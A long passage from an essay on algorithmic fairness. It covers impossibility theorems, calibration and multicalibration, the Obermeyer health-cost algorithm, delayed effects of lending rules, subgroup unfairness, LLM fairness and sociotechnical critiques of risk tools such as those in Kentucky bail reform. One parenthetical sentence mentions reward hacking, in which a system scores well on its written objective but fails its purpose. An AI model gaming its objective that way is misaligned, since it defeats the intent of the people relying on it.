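Bell and colleagues found that fair selections are easier to find when k, the number of people selected, is small, which they attribute to the higher predictive value at the top of a ranking. Another, less encouraging explanation is that a programme that selects very few people has a false positive rate near zero and a false negative rate near 100% in every group, so the gaps in percentage points must be small. Suppose it reaches 8% of the people in need in one group and 4% in another. The false negative rates, 92% and 96%, are within five points of each other, yet a person in need is twice as likely to get help in the first group. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) similarly argues that approximate fairness can mislead when one looks at what people gain or lose.

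Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, avoid this trap by comparing ratios. They asked whether a programme with limited places must choose worse candidates in order to reach people in need at equal rates across groups. The share of people in need whom a programme reaches is its *recall*, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. They studied four settings:

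- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- Housing inspectors in San Jose, California, could not visit all 4,500 of their multiple-unit properties each year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one state who were most likely to drop out.
- A hypothetical service would advise 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their target on a crowdfunding site.

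Rodolfa and colleagues chose a separate score threshold for each group using one cohort, then tested the thresholds on a later one. Without this adjustment, recall was higher in the favoured group by between 50% (Johnson County) and 250% (El Salvador). The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities, and precision (positive predictive value) changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

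They suggest that the length of the list explains the result. Near the top of a ranking, people in need are common on both sides of the cutoff, so a programme can replace some of one group's candidates with another's and lose little. They expect larger losses where a programme selects a larger share of people, or where the records predict much less well for one group. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), a follow-up on the Kansas project, gives this caution some support. The score ranked people about equally well across groups near the top, but further down it did worse for Black people than for White and Hispanic people. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) likewise found that the loss depends heavily on the share selected. Across six datasets, equal recall lowered overall recall by an average of 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, while demographic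 parity lowered it by up to 6.2.

These are good reasons to stop assuming that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), on property tax assessment, cites further cases in which researchers improved both by collecting more data or correcting biased data. But Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only one measure, and the theorems concern several. Their method does not ensure equal precision across groups, so a resident of Johnson County could still object that selections were correct more often for some groups than for others.

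### Conditions at different stages

Some researchers try to avoid the conflict by applying each condition at a different point in the decision. Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits them with identifying the exact conditions under which such scores exist. Their result does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, whose balance conditions concern average scores rather than decisions. However, Chouldechova's identity implies that the decisions will lack predictive parity. The method also needs a judge who decides only by a fixed cutoff, which Raghavan notes may not be admissible in practice.

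Other designs let the model pass some cases to a person. The model can meet every condition on the remaining cases if the two groups have equal base rates among them. The theorem still applies to the whole decision process, including the person.

A developer can also make the base rates equal by resampling the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that used this method on hiring data. Resampling seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but a check against audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

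### Which measure should give way?

If the conditions can't all be met at once, some of them may never have been requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that only calibration bears on fairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each carrying a coin of known bias. A predictor gives each coin's bias as its chance of heads and ignores the rooms. Nobody could predict better from the available information, and the rooms don't affect the result.

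Suppose, to put illustrative numbers on this, that each room holds 100 people. In room A, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%. In room B, half land heads 60% of the time and half 40%. The predictor flags every coin that is more likely than not to land heads. On average, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
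| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |

The base rates are equal and the scores are calibrated, but the error rates differ by a factor of four. If the predictor is fair, as it seems to be, then neither equal error rates nor predictive parity can be a necessary condition of fairness. The argument therefore supports Northpointe's calibrated scores but not its defence of the flags.

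The weak point in Hedden's example is the coin. Its bias is a physical fact, so no further information would improve the prediction, but a borrower's risk score depends on what the bank chose to record. If the bank's predictions resemble room B for one group because it never collected good data on that group, reliable borrowers in the group lose out because of the bank's ignorance. Hardt and colleagues wanted equalized odds partly to give the bank a reason to learn more. Calibration gives it no such reason, because a bank could score everyone by neighbourhood, ignore their incomes, and still have calibrated scores for each race. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but they are still useful as evidence of it.

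In Raghavan's summary, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that fairness concerns what a judge *does*, whereas calibration bears on what the judge should *believe*. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives because it indicates how a decision-maker balances the harms of the two errors. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 151 Black defendants for every 100 whose rearrest it failed to predict. For White defendants, the figure was 76. On Hellman's view, this difference suggests that the system gives less weight to the harm of needless detention when the defendant is Black.

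A difference in the ratio might suggest that, but the ratio can also differ when the same decision rule applies to everyone. For example, a county might flag anyone whose risk is above 50%. In one group, 100 people have a risk of 60% and 100 have a risk of 20%. The other group also has 100 people at 60%, but it has 300 at 20%.

| | 100 low-risk people | 300 low-risk people |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 40 | 40 |
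| False negatives | 20 | 60 |
| False positives per false negative | 2 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |

The county treats any two people with the same risk identically, so it shows no preference between the groups. A police force could lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more low-risk people from it, but this would not make the court fairer. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel call the underlying problem *infra-marginality*. Error rates depend on everyone in the group, including people far from the cutoff, while a change in policy affects only the people near it. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each action directly. This usually requires calibrated scores, though they do not consider calibration sufficient.

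Their argument is convincing when the risks are known, as they are in my table's imaginary county, but a real court has only estimates. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its members' estimated risks are too high, and a single cutoff holds them to a stricter standard while appearing neutral. Someone must also decide how much harm a needless detention does compared with a preventable offence, and whether it harms everyone equally. Infra-marginality is a good reason not to infer a preference directly from an error rate, but it does not show that the scores near the cutoff are reliable.

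### Calibration for many groups at once

A more demanding form of calibration can repair some of these faults. Suppose 100 women and 100 men of the same race all have a risk score of 30%, and 20 of the women and 40 of the men default. The score is calibrated for the race as a whole, but it overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. *Multicalibration*, which Reingold and three colleagues introduced in 2018, requires approximate calibration in each of a very large collection of overlapping groups, such as women, people under 25, and women under 25 in one town. The developer doesn't have to list the groups by hand, because the collection can include every group that a sufficiently simple program could pick out from the records. The training algorithm repeatedly searches for a group and a score level at which the predictions are wrong by more than a set tolerance, and corrects them,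 until it finds no more.

According to Communications of the ACM, researchers developed such "multigroup" definitions to combine the strengths of group fairness and individual fairness. The bank that looked only at neighbourhoods would now fail to meet them if its records contain incomes, because richer applicants would default less often than their scores implied. The definitions also don't require anyone to supply the measure of similarity that individual fairness needs.

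But multicalibration is still calibration, so the conflict with error rates remains and can get worse. In the example, the corrected scores are 20% for the women and 40% for the men. If the bank refuses anyone above 35%, the correction takes it from refusing none of these 200 people to refusing all the men, including the 60 who would repay. Bell and colleagues prove that dividing people by several attributes at once never reduces the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it. Multicalibration also can't correct outcomes that the police or the bank recorded wrongly, and it doesn't determine where to put the cutoff.

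A longer list of tests would not settle the matter either. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) consider criteria that compare the average of some quantity across two groups, as demographic parity does. They prove that if the groups' records differ in any way, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail another. The proof is sound, but its standard of fairness is very strict, since a difference in any function of the records counts as a failure, whether or not anyone has reason to care about it. Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is attainable, though the trade-off worsens as the difference in base rates grows.

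### Three families of response

Raghavan's survey sorts the replies to the theorems into three groups. Some researchers relax the conditions, as Bell and colleagues do. Others rank the conditions, on philosophical grounds or by asking the public, and Raghavan finds that "no consensus has emerged" from these debates. A third group re-examines the setting and asks why a judge should decide on the basis of predicted risk at all, and only this response leads to the study of institutions.

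The theorems do not compel anyone to reject risk assessment. Richardson and colleagues came close to claiming that they do. In a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court opposing risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system, they argued that "different racial fairness metrics are currently irreconcilable". Yet a judge who estimates risk without a tool faces the same conflict between metrics, so they need a separate argument against prediction itself. Bernard Harcourt argues that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do. He would have to object even to a perfect predictor, which satisfies every condition in the theorems.

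Sandra Mayson argues for keeping the prediction but treating a high score as a reason to support the person, not to blame them. As Raghavan points out, predictions of who needs support will still have unequal errors or poor calibration when base rates differ, but people may mind this less when the result is help rather than jail. Ben Green goes further and proposes to escape the impossibility by starting from social inequalities instead of the algorithm. Both proposals depend on facts outside the score, such as whether the county has support to offer the people it flags.

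## What can a satisfied fairness metric miss?

A developer can sidestep the theorems by choosing one metric and meeting it exactly, but still has to take as given the outcome in the records, the moment of the decision, the list of groups, and the decision itself. Sociotechnical critics call such omissions abstraction traps, but quantitative researchers found many of them too, mostly by measurement and modelling. Their findings count against the view that the field's turn towards institutions was a defeat for quantitative work.

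### Cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to choose patients. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial program. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, the data used to calculate those scores, and the patients' later medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for extra care, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

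The algorithm ignored race and predicted each patient's medical costs for the year. It was close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also similar in the top 5% of scores ($35,541 and $34,059). An auditor who used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues then ran the same kind of test with illness as the outcome. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

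The gap arises because Black patients generate $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure too, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. However, the gap also appeared in measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

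How many more Black patients would a better algorithm select? The figure in the study's abstract, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% of those automatically selected, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This required knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance. A more realistic estimate comes from three new models that they trained on the hospital's data, changing only the target:

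| Target of prediction | Black share of top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It also produced a group that accounts for less of the total bill, so a health system that mainly wants to save money could still defend the old target. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since saving money was one of the programme's aims. (Alignment researchers study a related failure, reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the objective as written but fails its purpose.)

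Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, close to the 18.3% that random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used stored data, and when the study appeared, the company and the researchers hoped to include the improvements in a future version but had not yet done so.

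The gap between arrests and offences in the COMPAS data is a similar problem but harder to correct. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 18% and 12%, so a score perfectly calibrated for arrest will rate the first group as riskier on average. A hospital can check its cost predictions against blood tests, but a court has no comparable record of the offences that police missed.

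*Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have reoffended if released, or whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Without these outcomes, developers usually test fairness against the same target they used to train the model. Any bias in that target can pass into the model, and the test will not reveal it.

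### What a loan does to the borrower

Decisions also change the people and places that later records describe. If police patrol more heavily where they have recorded more crime, they will record still more crime there. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work on this feedback loop and examines a simpler case, a single round of lending. It studies whether a fairness rule leaves the disadvantaged group better off, as measured by the group's average credit score.

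Let π(x) be the share of the group with score x, τ(x) the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) the expected change in that person's score after a loan. The group's average score then changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where the sum runs over all scores. Liu and colleagues call a negative result *active harm*.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulates lending in which a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it expects a profit only from borrowers whose chance of repayment is above 80%. As long as the bank's threshold is higher than the two-thirds borrowers need, lending purely for profit cannot lower a group's average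 score. A fairness rule can remove this protection by giving the bank a reason to lend below its own threshold.

A small example uses the same gains and losses. Group A has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying and 80 have a 50% chance. Group B has 900 people, 630 with a 90% chance and 270 with a 50% chance. Counting the profit on one repaid loan as 1, the results are:

| | Profit only | Demographic parity |
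|---|---|---|
| Loans in group A | 20 (20%) | 70 (70%) |
| Loans in group B | 630 (70%) | 630 (70%) |
| Bank's expected profit | 325 | 250 |
| Average change in group A's scores | +10.5 | −8.3 |

The bank could also have achieved parity by lending to only 20% of group B, but its profit would have dropped to 100. Overlending to group A costs the bank less because the group is small. Of the 50 extra borrowers, about 25 repay and gain 75 points each, while about 25 default and lose 150 each. The selection rates are equal, but group A's average score is lower than if the bank had made no loans to the group.

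Equal opportunity would do slightly more harm in this example. To lend to the same share of reliable borrowers in both groups, the bank would make about 78 loans in group A, and the group's average score would fall by about 11 points. Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they ran their model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black people as the disadvantaged group. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered Black people's average score, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as lending for profit did. When the loss was ten times the profit, neither rule caused harm. The bank is then so cautious that it refuses many people who would benefit from a loan, and a fairness rule can lead it to lend to some of them.

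They conclude that no single rule gives the better result in every setting. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule, if the bank already lends to a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's. Fairness rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because the extra loans go to people who are more likely to repay than the bank estimated. Such underestimation is a common reason for wanting a fairness rule, so the model provides some support for demographic parity as well as a reason for caution.

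The credit scores were real, but the lending was simulated, and the 75-point gains and 150-point losses were assumptions. The model also assumes that a refusal doesn't affect the applicant's score, and it ignores whatever else a loan makes possible, such as buying a car to get to work. It shows how a parity rule could do harm, but it doesn't measure how often that has happened.

Liu and colleagues' alternative is also quantitative. The bank would maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the simulation, it would set its lending cutoff at a two-thirds chance of repayment, or as close to that as the limit allows. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) goes further with a training algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a level chosen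 by the user. Both approaches depend on knowing how decisions affect people later. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), methods that reduce delayed harm typically estimate it from data on what happened after earlier decisions. A bank would have to follow its borrowers over time to use such methods.

### Equal averages, unequal subgroups

In the lending example, half of the extra borrowers gained while group A's average fell. Fairness metrics are averages too, and they can hide differences within a group even when every figure is correct. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a case with two attributes. Applied to 400 loan applicants, 100 in each combination of race and gender, it looks like this:

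| Loans granted | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A bank can lend to half of Black applicants, half of White applicants, half of men and half of women, and still refuse every Black woman. Its lending satisfies demographic parity for race and for gender. If half of the applicants in each combination of race and gender would repay, it also satisfies equal opportunity for race and for gender, even though it refuses every Black woman who would repay.

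Nobody is likely to build this model on purpose, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites the same result from 2019 work, in which several common fairness algorithms often equalised rates for single attributes but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

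The obvious remedy is to test the combined groups, but 18 yes-or-no attributes already give 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a rich family of subgroups for a violation is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem that nobody expects a fast method to solve every time. In practice, ordinary learning programs often solve such problems well, so the researchers used them to build a counterpart to multicalibration for error rates and selection rates. One program looks for the subgroup that a model treats worst, and another adjusts the model. On a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, this method roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups while keeping some predictive accuracy.

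No method can protect every possible subgroup, so someone has to choose which ones to protect. The people for whom a model's predictions are wrong are themselves a subgroup, and any imperfect model is unfair to them by definition.

Correcting the overall figure can also leave some people worse off. Ruggieri and colleagues trained a model on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then used Hardt and colleagues' method of separate thresholds to bring recall in each racial group closer to the national average. The correction worked nationally, but its effects varied within states. The original model had favoured Asian people in Connecticut, but the corrected one put them at a disadvantage, and in Alaska the recall of Asian people fell further behind the average. Accuracy also fell by up to 10% in some states. A few of these groups must be small, so chance may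 explain part of the change. The national correction reduced the average gap from 0.258 to 0.119, and setting thresholds separately for five clusters of similar states reduced it slightly further, to 0.105.

More detailed comparisons are not always better. If an employer compares only applicants with the same education, a disparity caused by unequal access to education disappears from the figures. Ruggieri and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on what causes what, which may not be clear from the data alone.

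### Models with no fixed decision

A bank or a court at least knows which decision it wants to make fairly. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may be used for tasks as different as drafting an email, summarising a medical record and assessing a job application. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) argues that the usual fairness metrics do not carry over to such a model.

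Error rates and calibration describe how a model performs on a particular population with recorded outcomes. A court can check a risk tool on local defendants, but internet text doesn't list people and their outcomes, and a general-purpose model has no single population of users to test it on. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no non-trivial model can be fair on every population it might be applied to. Individual fairness has a similar problem, because no single measure of similarity suits every task.

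Which attributes a model should ignore also depends on the task. A lender may have to ignore an applicant's gender, whereas a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing all information that could be sensitive in some setting would make the model of little use in any setting. Developers cannot simply delete such details from the training text, because writing reveals them indirectly and often makes no sense without them. Testing each component separately is not enough, because two models that are fair on their own can produce unfair results together.

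Researchers test language models for stereotypes, for example by comparing how they complete sentences about different groups. Anthis and colleagues consider these tests informative but insufficient, because a model could pass them and still treat people unfairly in a particular use. They recommend evaluating each use in its own context, with the people it affects taking part in the design. Developers would have to share information about how people use their models. Researchers could not study every use by hand, so other AI systems would do some of the testing, though Anthis and colleagues warn that these systems could introduce their own biases.

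The paper's argument is conceptual and establishes less than its title claims. The paper acknowledges that it does not develop its claims mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the difficulties. It also says that several group metrics cannot be satisfied together in real settings "even to an approximation", which is hard to reconcile with the approximate solutions that Bell and colleagues found. Its case is strongest against certifying a general-purpose model as fair once and for all. If an employer uses the model only to sort applications for one job, there is again a definite decision and a definite group of applicants. The employer can compare selection rates immediately, and error rates too if it later learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

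## What did the sociotechnical critics argue?

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, and that calling a model fair is a category error because a model is only one component of such a system. On this view, testing the model cannot establish fairness, even for a court or an employer that has one definite decision to make and can test on the right people. The paper describes five forms of this error, which it calls abstraction traps.

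The criticism came partly from inside the field. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped turn the 80% rule into a formal measure of bias. The paper blames the field's limits on "our primarily technical worldview".

Its main example is a risk score for pretrial hearings. In large urban courts these hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). The judge can keep the defendant in jail, release them on conditions such as cash bail or electronic monitoring, or release them without conditions.

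### The judge as part of the system

Developers fall into the *framing trap* when they model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. A pretrial score predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime, but the defendant cares about being released. A judge makes that decision and may follow the score, ignore it, or follow it more readily for some people than for others.

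Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White defendants would all stay out of trouble if released. A tool recommends detention for 20% of each group, so its false positive rates are equal. Judges accept every recommendation to detain but overrule 25% of the release recommendations for Black defendants and 10% of those for White defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention, judge agrees | 200 | 200 |
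| Tool recommends release, judge detains | 200 | 80 |
| Released | 600 | 720 |
| Share detained needlessly | 40% | 28% |

The developer's guarantee of equal error rates covers only the tool's predictions, not the court's decisions. Judges overrule recommendations often enough for this difference to matter. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

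Selbst and colleagues want developers to include at least one social element within the model's boundary, along with the technical ones, and to state which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. They admit that including everybody would destroy the benefits of abstraction. The framing trap is therefore an objection to where developers draw the boundary, and a developer with data on judges' decisions can answer it quantitatively. The definition of equalized odds allows a county to apply it to the bottom row of the table.

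A model of the judge may go out of date, however, because the tool itself can change how people behave. Developers who overlook this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. Judges might defer to a number that looks rigorous, or resent a private company's influence on their work, and their habits may change as they get used to the scores. Defendants have a reason to lie when the COMPAS questionnaire asks how many of their friends have been arrested. A county might adopt a tool to reduce detention and then, after an election, use it to keep people in jail. The tool can also change the purpose of a decision. Lawyers recognise at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only danger to the public. A judge who sees the score at sentencing may start to give the other reasons less weight.

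### What happened in Kentucky

Selbst and colleagues mostly present these effects as possibilities, but Kentucky provides some evidence of them. In a policy brief on reforms there and in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects of risk tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

In 2011 a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson's study of the reform, which covered more than a million cases, found a large change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases. Both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. White defendants gained more than Black defendants, largely because judges in mostly White rural counties eased their bail decisions more than city judges did. Once Stevenson accounted for regional trends,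 she found no effect on the racial gap in detention.

The economist Alex Albright studied how algorithmic recommendations affect bail decisions by comparing defendants with the same level of risk. Courts usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains, Kentucky had been scoring defendants since 1976 and added recommendations later. Judges already had the scores, so the recommendations gave them no new information about risk, yet recommendations of leniency raised the use of lenient bail by 50%. Albright's explanation is that judges can more easily defend a release that goes wrong when the official advice was to release. But judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

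Stevenson attributes the statewide difference to which judges responded to the reform, while Albright attributes it to which defendants' cases they responded in. Under either explanation, an audit of the scores alone could not have found the difference. The evidence supports the diagnosis of Selbst and colleagues but does not settle the remedy. It could be read as a reason for Kentucky to drop the tool or to give judges less freedom to overrule it.

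### Can a definition of fairness be reused?

Programmers value code that works anywhere, and fairness researchers have designed methods to match, including a "fair wrapper" that fits around any existing classifier. The *portability trap* is moving such a method into a setting where its assumptions fail. Some methods assume that the records are accurate enough, which may suit a county whose police treat neighbourhoods evenly. Others assume that the groups are really alike and that a difference in the records is a distortion, which may suit a county that patrols one neighbourhood far more heavily. Moving a tool from one county to the other might remove a real difference between the groups or preserve a false one.

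Retraining on local records helps, but it adapts the tool only to differences in how often events occur. The new county may also have different ideas about what is fair. Selbst and colleagues accept that a tool which models one court well will not be portable. However, they do not measure how poorly tools work when moved, and a small county with few records may have no good alternative to borrowing another county's tool.

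The *formalism trap* is mistaking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of fairness. The choice between conflicting definitions has to depend on the setting. An employer screening job applications may worry little about false positives because an interview will catch them, but a false positive in court sends someone to jail.

Selbst and colleagues also doubt that any formula can capture fairness. Much of discrimination law concerns procedure. Firing a worker because of race is illegal, but firing the same worker for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. A developer who only enforces the 80% rule leaves out most of the law, because the rule is just the first step in a legal argument. If selection rates differ by more than the rule allows, the employer may show that the test is related to the job, and the worker may answer that the employer refused an equally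 effective test that discriminates less.

Selbst and colleagues add that fairness is politically contested, so anyone who fixes a definition in code takes a side. This argument is weaker than it seems, because statutes also fix contested definitions, and a judge has to settle on some view of fairness before a five-minute hearing ends. The difference is that people know who wrote a statute and can challenge or repeal it. Selbst and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say that avoiding the trap doesn't require rejecting mathematics. For pretrial scores, they suggest an interpretable model and a formal opportunity for the defence lawyer to dispute the data or argue that the client's case is different. They worry more about what sociologists call *rhetorical closure*, in which a profession agrees that it has solved a problem and moves on. For example, developers might assume that a court's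 software is fair because it contains a definition of fairness.

### Whether to build the tool

A designer who starts with a model and gradually adds context may never ask whether anyone needs the model. This is the *solutionism trap*, and Selbst and colleagues advise designers to check for it before the other four. Suppose a county wants fewer people in jail before trial. The designer should compare a risk score with the existing hearings and with policies that need no prediction, such as releasing by default everyone charged with a nonviolent crime. The designer should begin designing a score only if that option looks best or the law requires it.

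This is sensible advice, but one argument for it is weak. Selbst and colleagues claim that when too little is known about a setting, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. They give no evidence for this, and a policy of release by default would also have uncertain effects. Doing nothing isn't necessarily neutral. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied bail in New York City, where the nearly random assignment of judges let them estimate the average risk of misconduct among all defendants of each race, including those the judges had detained. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants to the disparate impact of release decisions. A county that rejects a tool still relies on judges, so it needs to know how they make these decisions.

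### Assumptions hidden in definitions

Green and Hu (2018) argue in *The Myth in the Methodology* that the language of mathematics hides the moral choices in every formal definition of fairness. They call these hidden choices "silent normative assumptions". They criticize individual fairness, for example, because its similarity metric makes the result seem objective without resolving disagreements about who is similar.

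The charge is a little unfair to Dwork and colleagues, who had invited public argument about the metric. It applies better to group metrics. A court that demands equal false positive rates has already assumed that it may detain people because of a prediction, and it treats differences between groups as the test of fairness. A tool that wrongly flagged half of the harmless defendants in both groups would pass that test. Green and Hu point out that researchers argued at length about the racial gap in COMPAS's errors while neglecting how often the tool was wrong overall.

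Defenders of formal methods can rightly answer that people can at least criticize the assumptions written into a formula, whereas nobody can inspect a judge's instincts. But the equation for equal error rates doesn't include the decision to jail people on a prediction, so people debating the equation can easily overlook that decision.

Green and Hu also object to the phrase "impossibility of fairness". They fear it encourages a lazy relativism, in which every choice is as good as any other because none is perfect. They take the theorems to show that there are no easy answers, though some answers could still be right.

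*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) traces similar habits to American antidiscrimination law. Hoffmann draws on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that the Supreme Court had come to look for a blameworthy individual and a narrow causal link between that person's conduct and the harm, which left wider social conditions outside its reach. She thinks fairness researchers have kept this way of thinking but replaced the bad actor with "bad data" or "bad algorithms". An investigator who traces unequal detention to one biased variable and stops after removing it treats the rest of the court process as neutral.

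Hoffmann next objects that the law considers one kind of disadvantage at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men in claims about race and with White women in claims about sex. Each comparison group has an advantage that Black women lack. The subgroup tests of Kearns and colleagues can detect this sort of gap. But a longer list of disadvantaged groups would not satisfy Hoffmann, because she wants to know how institutions produce both disadvantage and advantage. She also thinks the debate focuses too much on a limited set of goods, such as rights, opportunities and wealth.

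Looking for a single source of bias can still help a great deal. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the hospital algorithm's bias to the target it was trained to predict, and changing the target removed most of the bias in a test. Hoffmann could fairly reply that this change would leave the barriers to medical care in place. But it would move sicker patients up the list, which is worth doing even before those barriers are removed.

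### Where a disparity came from

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain many of these faults with a distinction from political philosophy. An *ideal* theorist describes a perfectly just society and judges real society by how far it falls short, while a *non-ideal* theorist starts from an injustice that people complain about and asks what causes it and who should correct it. Fazelpour and Lipton regard most fairness research as ideal theory on a small scale. The researcher imagines a fair world in which some statistic is equal across groups, measures the gap in the real world, and adjusts the model until the gap closes.

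The size of a gap between groups does not show what caused it. In American universities, Asian students are overrepresented relative to White students, and Black students are underrepresented. Demographic parity counts both differences as violations. But discrimination helps to explain the underrepresentation of Black students, while Asian students are overrepresented despite discrimination. A university that applied the same correction to both gaps would ignore this important difference in their causes.

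Closing a gap between groups can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Lipton and two colleagues used data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science to examine methods that enforce demographic parity without giving the model anyone's gender. Such a model can admit more women only by favouring traits that are more common among women, such as an interest in human-computer interaction. The model equalised overall admission rates, but it favoured applicants in subfields where women were already well represented and penalised women who wanted to work in machine learning, a subfield with few women.

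A disparity between groups also does not show how responsibility for it should be divided. If poor schools leave one group with weaker qualifications, a disparity in hiring reflects what the schools did as well as what the employer did. Similarly, if heavy policing gives one group longer arrest records, a disparity in a judge's decisions partly reflects the policing. Comparing groups does not reveal the wrong done by a judge who refuses parole to everyone, whatever the facts of the case.

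Fazelpour and Lipton apply the same reasoning to the impossibility theorems. A decision-maker controls only its own predictions, not people's circumstances, recorded details or outcomes, and the theorems show that it cannot end every disparity by its own actions. This reading is helpful, but they go too far when they treat the theorems as simply confirming that the actual world falls short of the ideal. The conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' medical example, where base rates differ between women and men, would also arise in a perfectly just society.

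Fazelpour and Lipton's non-ideal alternative is demanding because it requires a causal account of how the disparity arose and of how the proposed remedy will affect everyone involved over time. Liu and colleagues had to rely on assumptions about the effects of even a single round of loans. Fazelpour and Lipton give no worked example of a decision made in the way they recommend, and they expect the necessary judgements to require human thought for the foreseeable future.

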